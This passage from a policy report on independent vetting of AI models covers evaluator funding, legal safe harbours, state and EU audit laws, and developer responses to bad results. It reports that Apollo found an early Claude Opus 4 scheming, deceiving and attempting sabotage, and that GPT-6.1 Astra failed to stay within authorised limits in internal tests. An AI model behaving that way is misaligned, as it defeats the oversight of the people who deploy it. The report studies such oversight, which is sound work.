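| Philanthropy | Evaluators can study questions nobody else will pay for | Donations are unpredictable, and donors have views of their own | Many donors and long grants |

American experience shows that public funding for evaluators can be fragile. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes how the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025 and turned towards competitiveness and national security, while layoffs at its parent agency, NIST, threatened its staffing. The problem extends beyond AI. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer than five full-time staff dedicated to evaluating its programmes.

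A compulsory pooled levy looks like the best main source of funding for tests before a release. If it were voluntary, a company could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a report. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, which would be quick, but the forum's members are the companies whose models the fund would pay to have evaluated. Philanthropy would still be useful for evaluators who want to criticise the fund's own work.

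### The cost of keeping evaluators apart

Strict separation could make evaluations worse. The people best at getting the most out of a model often work for its developer or used to, and a ban on former employees would exclude many of them. A newly assigned team would also spend part of its time learning how the company's systems work, and some evaluations last only a week. A company may also share its secrets more readily with people it knows. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's reports before it got employee-level access.

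This argument supports long assignments but gives little reason to let the developer choose. A fund could assign a team to a company for two or three years, long enough to learn its systems, and pay a second team to check a sample of its work. Former employees could take part if they had sold their shares and weren't judging their own past work. The Gujarat results are encouraging because firms with existing ties to the industry reported more honestly once their incentives changed.

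### Evaluators who don't wait for an invitation

Some of the most useful checks have come from people the developer did not hire. The Michigan team studied the Epic Sepsis Model with its own hospital's records, and the LessWrong author audited SWE-bench Pro using public tasks. These evaluators have no contract to lose and choose their own questions, but they usually see only the finished product, often after its release. Their work counts as vetting when it informs a later decision, for example when a buyer tests a tool before relying on it.

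A licence can forbid a buyer from testing an AI tool. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that was about to become one of the first academic buyers of a new AI tool. The school had experts in AI governance and a standing committee on AI, but the contract prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that it may have had more leverage than it expected, or that the vendor included the clause by default.

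The example of one unnamed school isn't enough to establish how common these clauses are, but a small clinic would have less bargaining power and might not notice such a clause at all. A ban on testing most hinders the checking of claims that a system is fit for a particular use, because the buyer often has the best evidence about its own work. US federal agencies are better protected because government guidance requires them to monitor the AI they use and avoid contracts that would prevent necessary testing, though a new administration could withdraw that guidance. Other buyers could likewise refuse to sign contracts that prevent them from testing the product or sharing the results.

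Searching a public model for jailbreaks looks just like attacking it, so the developer's software may automatically close researchers' accounts, and its lawyers may accuse them of breaking the terms of service. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who test in good faith and follow certain rules, such as reporting dangerous findings privately first and leaving other people's data alone. It could be a law or a promise by the developer not to sue. To be useful, it should also let researchers keep their accounts.

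Criminals could pose as researchers, but registration before testing and limits on the most dangerous requests would reduce this risk. An outside body should decide who qualifies, since a developer could otherwise exclude its critics. A developer also can't waive other people's rights. If a test damages someone else's systems, as UK AISI's agents could have done, the developer's promise won't protect the tester from the owner's legal claims.

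The AI Evaluator Forum's protections against lawsuits apply to embedded evaluators. The signatories also want broader access for independent researchers, but don't specify legal protections for those researchers.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also need help from employees, who have more to lose than outsiders do. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's reporting, gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted for the Hugging Face investigation. The suspicion therefore concerned a METR contractor rather than METR itself.

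OpenAI's security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the firings. OpenAI's research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They also referred, without giving details, to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described publicly, and denied that the three were fired for raising safety concerns.

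The researchers dispute this. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni told the Journal that he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

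Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether the firings were retaliation. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in preventing leaks, and keeping personnel matters private is normal, but its silence also makes its account impossible to check. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting the firings as retaliation.

Whoever is right, the firings could make evaluations harder. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers feared the way OpenAI handled the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Korbak later said former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties. He wants companies to set clear rules for contact between staff and auditors. Before an evaluator arrives, a company could tell its staff in writing what they may share, with whom and through which channel.

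An approved channel that the employer can read is fine for ordinary questions, but it won't reassure an employee who wants to report something the company would rather hide. Such an employee needs a confidential way to contact an outside body that can investigate without revealing who contacted it.

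## Legal requirements for vetting and the power to stop a release

A developer can ignore an evaluator's findings even when the evaluator is independent, well paid and safe from retaliation. Whether a bad result stops a release depends on who has the authority to act on it. For general-purpose models, this is usually the developer, because few laws require anyone else's approval.

### What the main rules require

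| Rule | Who checks | When | Against what standard | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device review | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Before sale, for most riskier devices | Safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to a device already on sale | Refusal, recalls and court orders |
| China's generative AI rules | The provider or a firm it hires, then the regulator | Before launch to the public | Mainly rules about content | Refusal to register the service, or suspension |
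| EU AI Act (most powerful general-purpose models) | The developer, with the European Commission able to run its own tests | Before and after release | The Act's duties to test for and reduce serious risks | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, restriction or recall |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Around the time of release | The Code and the developer's own risk criteria | None of its own |
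| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Every year from 2028 | The law and the developer's own safety framework | Action by the attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | The attorney general | After a suspected violation, from 2027 | Duties to publish, follow and report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Evaluators with a state designation | Whenever a company asks for it | Criteria due by 2028 | The evaluator loses its designation |
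| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors | Whenever they audit compliance with state law, from 2029 | Recognised industry standards | Removal from the register |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) substantiation rule | FTC staff | Usually after an advertisement appears | A reasonable basis for the claim | Orders, and fines for breaking them |

Only the American device review and the Chinese rules require an official's approval before release. The EU's rules create duties before release but don't require approval for general-purpose models. The state laws and the FTC's rule don't give anyone outside the company a chance to stop a model before deployment.

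### Approval before use

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Like Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, this comparison is only as good as the judgement about the older product. The FDA mainly reviews the manufacturer's evidence rather than testing the device itself, which helps explain how cleared devices could reach patients without clinical testing, as Tobey and colleagues described. American law also exempts some software that advises doctors, and the Epic Sepsis Model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA review.

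Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required providers to pass a security assessment and register before launching a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Under the accompanying technical requirements, providers must sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions mostly cover forbidden political content, discrimination and similar matters.

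A service that gave an unacceptable answer 8% of the time would pass such a test about 99% of the time. That standard may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but it would be far too lax for instructions on making a weapon. An approval scheme has the power to stop a release, which other schemes lack, but it may not test the claims that matter most for safety.

### Duties and audits without approval

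The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce serious risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing risk.

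NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes outside evaluation as something the Act recommends but doesn't require. The Code goes further for companies that sign it. They must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or an early search for evaluators has failed. They also owe the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, with a short extension in some cases. The office doesn't have to approve the report. If it later finds a serious problem, the Commission can demand that the developer restrict the model or withdraw it. (The Act has separate rules for AI in areas such as hiring and education. They require an assessment before sale, often by the developer itself, but don't apply yet.)

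An Illinois law, SB 315, requires yearly independent audits of large AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a safety law for large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, puts the first deadline at 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so someone harmed by a model can't sue under it.

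The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the developer writes and publishes this framework itself and must comply with it. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its own policy without finding out whether a claim about a model is true. The timing is also a problem, because a developer that releases a model every six weeks would release eight or nine between audits.

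Illinois requires some information sooner. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists what large developers must disclose about a new model, including summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. A buyer or journalist could at least see when no outside evaluator took part. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that developers must normally send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months. They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone's life is in imminent danger. These duties cover models that are never released to the public, which FDA-style approval before sale would not.

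The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act instead uses the same core template as the California and Illinois laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It relies on publication, incident reports and fines. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

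Researchers scored the frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", so an auditor would struggle to show that a company broke its promise. The scores involve judgement and measure what the documents promise, not what the companies do, so a company with a vague framework may still act carefully.

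### Proof on demand

The FTC's rule on ordinary selling claims requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. How much evidence they need depends on the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the cost of getting better evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. The FTC thus requires more evidence when a false claim would do more harm, though it doesn't use explicit numbers as Kaur's method does.

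In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Workado to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The company had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. Workado was required to have evidence before it advertised, but the claim was checked only after customers had relied on it.

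The rule suits claims that a product can do a task. It is less useful when a system card claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the people at risk may never have seen the card or bought anything. The FTC would also have to prove its case after the fact, when the ability could already be in use.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump announced the White House Accord, a document signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to NPR, the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices.

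The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company can also keep its promise to have its safety practices assessed without anyone checking the claims behind a particular release. The assessor may not be fully independent either. NPR points out that Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and that neither firm's press release mentioned the potential conflict. The government testing agreements described earlier are also voluntary, so CAISI can warn a developer but cannot block a release.

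### Licensing the people who check

California's two new laws regulate evaluators instead of models. SB 813 creates a status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies officially recognised as competent to assess AI systems. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the methods and metrics they plan to use. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending IVOs, and must consider conflicts of interest, poor records, false statements and cybersecurity lapses.

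An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The company can still choose its own evaluator, as in the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, although an IVO risks losing its designation. SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to hire an IVO in order to develop or deploy a system.

AB 1405 is stricter about conduct. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must be registered from 2029. Auditors can't evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was a company employee with significant responsibility for the audited system. The report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in access.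 But the auditor only has to give this report to the company, so the public may never see it.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar schemes elsewhere. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by a federally licensed IVO, which is still too seldom to cover every release.

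### The boundary of a finding

Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to state exactly what it covers. The record would name the system's version, purpose and permitted uses, the people who operate it or are affected by it, the data and tools connected to it, and the safeguards. It would also list what the evaluator left out. The finding would apply only within that scope, so a company couldn't advertise that an IVO had verified its brand or its whole family of models.

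An employer might use the same language model to draft emails and to screen job applicants. An IVO might reasonably skip vetting the email drafting, because a person reads each email and mistakes are easy to fix. But screening can unfairly deny someone a job, and the applicant may never learn why. A finding that the model writes accurate emails is no evidence that it screens applicants fairly.

A finding can fail to transfer even when the task and the software stay the same. Imagine a sepsis alarm that catches 60% of cases and goes off wrongly for 10% of healthy patients, in every hospital. In a ward where 7% of patients develop sepsis, the share of alarms that are right is

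(0.60 × 0.07) / (0.60 × 0.07 + 0.10 × 0.93) ≈ 31%

In a ward where 1% develop it, the share falls to about 6%. Nurses in the first ward may find the alarm useful, but those in the second would soon learn to ignore it.

A new hospital doesn't have to start from nothing each time, but it does have to check for differences like this one.

Kalkar and colleagues also propose a way to settle disputes over access. Before testing, the IVO would write down what it needed and why. A company that objected would have to offer an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. If the company still didn't provide the evidence, the IVO could issue a finding of insufficient evidence, so the company would gain nothing by withholding it. This is the best idea in the paper, but it requires a legal mandate because a company that dislikes the arbitrator can leave a voluntary scheme. Two of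 the paper's four writers belong to Humane Intelligence, and all four belong to other organisations in the field, so they may have a professional interest in more evaluation.

### After an unfavourable result

A developer that gets a bad result can respond in several ways.

| Decision | When it makes sense | What an outsider should check next |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The fault looks fixable, or the result is inconclusive | Whether the fix holds against new variations of the test |
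| Limited release | The danger depends on who has access | Whether the company can keep other people out |
| Added safeguards | The model has a dangerous ability, but the company can block its misuse | Whether the safeguards withstand a serious attack |
| Cancellation | No known fix or safeguard is good enough | Whether the company still uses the model internally |
| Release anyway | The test was faulty, or the benefits clearly outweigh the risk | Whether the reasons for overruling the result are in writing |

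The last option is sometimes justified. If the login service was down for most of a test, as in the network attack example, it would be silly to cancel a release over that test. But the developer has a strong interest in deciding that an unwelcome test was faulty, so someone without that interest should have to agree.

In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, either publicly or inside Anthropic. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card. Anthropic had seen similar problems itself, traced many of them to the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions, and said that later training had largely fixed them. It released the final version on 22 May.

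Apollo's advice was about an early version that Anthropic didn't release, so Anthropic didn't simply overrule it. But the system card includes no new verdict from Apollo on the final version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's claim that the fix had worked. A retest by Apollo would have been the obvious next step. The original result also calls for some caution, because many of Apollo's scenarios were extreme and the early version's sabotage attempts would probably have failed in practice.

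The second case ended differently. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI acted on its own evidence, at considerable commercial cost. The decision came after the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing. It stopped only that version, and UK AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

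In both cases, the developer had the power to stop the release. Apollo could only advise. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay a release, but it is part of the company. No law required either developer to get anyone's consent, and OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra if its leaders had judged the same results differently. The two cases show that a bad result can change a release when the people in charge want it to, but they are too few to establish whether developers take their own findings more seriously than those of outsiders.

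Cancelling a launch also doesn't settle whether the company can use the model internally. Apollo's advice covered internal use, while the reports about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned its public release. Since some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models OpenAI was running internally, whoever stops a release should specify which uses the decision covers.

Stelling and colleagues found that most safety frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Companies could fix this without a new law by naming the person who decides, the result that would stop a launch, and the person who can overrule it.

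It is hard to decide when a public authority should be able to step in. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack or biological weapon that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A high bar protects developers from arbitrary orders, but "imminent" doesn't suit a check before release, because the harm may depend on what thousands of users do with the model months later. If the authority could only delay a launch until someone repeated a disputed test, its mistakes would do less damage.

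### When a finding expires

Even a sound finding becomes less reliable as things change. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) proposes that every evaluation result should carry a label stating the strength of the evidence, the conditions it applies to and a date after which someone should repeat the test. Ratings by paid online workers might be good for weeks and a controlled study with people for months, while a mathematical proof would never expire. Once a result expired, its reliability would drop to a low level that means "uncertain" rather than "disproved".

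Gilda and Gilda offer little evidence for particular dates. Other researchers have found that public benchmarks can become contaminated within 6 to 12 months, but Gilda and Gilda leave the decay rates of other kinds of results to future work. They also cap the reliability of each type of evidence, for instance at 0.70 for a score from an AI judge. They base this cap partly on a study of how faithfully models describe their own reasoning, which is a different ability from grading answers, so the caps are better understood as suggestions.

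An event will often be a better trigger for a release decision than a date. The event could be a new version of the model (as with Claude Mythos Preview), better software around it (as with GPT-6 Astra's puzzle games), a move to another hospital (as with the second Epic sepsis model), or a new method of attack (such as UK AISI's automated jailbreaks).

A developer doesn't have to repeat every test after each event. New attacks make it necessary to retest the safeguards, but they aren't evidence about whether the model can design a virus. Deciding what to retest is harder for a new version of the model, because training can change abilities that nobody meant to change. Evaluators can treat the new version like the switch from an early version to the final one, and start by repeating the most important tests.

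The FDA lets a device manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes to its software and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. AI developers could agree on similar plans with their evaluators, though the effects of an update are much harder to predict for a general-purpose model than for a device with one job.

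Expiry also affects arguments built from several findings. If a release depends on tests of both the model's abilities and its safeguards, a fresh result for one can't make up for a stale result for the other. Gilda and Gilda make a similar point about averages. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy. The mean is a respectable 0.79, but if the job requires accurate facts, the decision should be based on the 0.41 score.

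Expiry dates on findings could tempt companies to rerun an easy test just to get a new date. To prevent this, whoever renews a finding should be required to say what has changed since the last test and why the old tasks still cover it.

### Delay, large firms and false reassurance

The most common objection to required vetting is that it delays releases. If a model would help doctors or defend networks, each week of delay withholds that help, and a competitor abroad may not wait. This is a good argument against sending every update through a long approval process. It is weaker for the few releases that come close to a dangerous threshold, where wrongly accepting a claim is much more harmful.

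The AI industry has hardly tested how much delay it could bear. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to evaluate Astra in five business days and got four, although at least 20 are often necessary according to the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. SecureBio had to narrow its evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that only a legal mandate would change this. A law that guaranteed evaluators 20 business days would delay such a release by about three weeks, or less if they could prepare their tests on an early version.

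Required vetting could also favour large companies. OpenAI can easily afford a $1 million evaluation that could put a start-up out of business. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, note that in other industries, powerful corporations have sometimes argued for complicated standards because these keep competitors out.

The state laws limit the burden on start-ups fairly well by reserving their strictest duties for large developers. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at $500 million in yearly revenue, and Illinois follows the Californian thresholds closely. However, a small company exempt from these duties could also build a dangerous model. A levy like the one Koivula and Tlaie proposed could pay for its evaluation. The rules for evaluators may also burden small groups, which will find it harder than accounting firms to prepare applications and keep records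 for ten years.

The third worry is that a certificate will make people careless. A buyer may see that an IVO has approved a system and skip its own tests. A company could also use a favourable audit to defend itself in court, even if the audit didn't cover the fault that caused the harm. Under SB 813's sensible compromise, the fact that an audit took place is relevant in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system but doesn't settle the case. The state must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any system.

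The quality of the auditors is harder to guarantee. When AB 1405 was still a draft, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative committee that it was premature. According to Citizen Portal, she argued that there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them would lead to uneven audits and distrust. The final law partly addresses this by requiring auditors to follow recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and for many claims about AI they aren't. That is a reason to register auditors carefully and not to overstate what registration means, though waiting for mature standards could leave claims unchecked for many more years.

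### Do evaluations borrow the authority of standards?

Abdu and Jacobs raise a deeper objection, that AI evaluations often come before agreement on a standard and take its place. A technical standard, such as one for medical devices, usually comes from a long process in which experts and affected groups agree on the right way to do something, and evaluators then test whether a product meets it. With AI, they argue, companies and researchers publish tests of "safety" or "fairness", and officials treat the results as if they came from a standards body, without a public debate about what those words should mean.

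Whose safety counts, which harms to test for and how much risk is acceptable are political decisions. When they are treated as technical details, they pass from lawmakers, and from specialists in fields such as civil rights or consumer protection, to AI specialists, many of whom work for the companies that sell AI. A company can also pick the evaluations that suit it, because there are so many and there is so little agreement about them.

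Even the way of combining scores can be such a choice. Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 models on ten tests from a public leaderboard, once by their average score and once by their worst. The two top fives had no model in common. Someone who wants an excellent specialist may prefer the ranking by average, while someone who fears a bad failure should prefer the ranking by worst score. A leaderboard's publisher makes this choice for readers by printing only one of them.

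Abdu and Jacobs rely on history and on statements by companies and officials, so they don't measure how often an evaluation has misled a policymaker. Their argument about thresholds is persuasive, though. No experiment can show that a 1% chance of success at a cyberattack is acceptable. Anthropic itself decided how much help with a weapon is too much when it wrote its CB-2 threshold.

They say that governing by evaluation isn't the problem, but they want public deliberation to settle the standards before anyone tests against them. The screening questions in this report fit that order fairly well, since they ask for a stated claim and a threshold set in advance. But setting a threshold early doesn't make it legitimate if the developer set it alone. Reporting metrics instead of pass marks, as Wexler prefers, avoids part of this problem by leaving the decision to the person who uses the result,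 where there is one.

SB 813 gives technical experts a stronger role in identifying standards than consumer, labour and civil society groups. The working groups that help to identify standards must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, while consumer, labour and civil society groups are among the parties the agency consults "as appropriate". The agency could still invite nurses who will work with a sepsis alarm, or the people who defend hospital networks, to help decide how many failures are acceptable.
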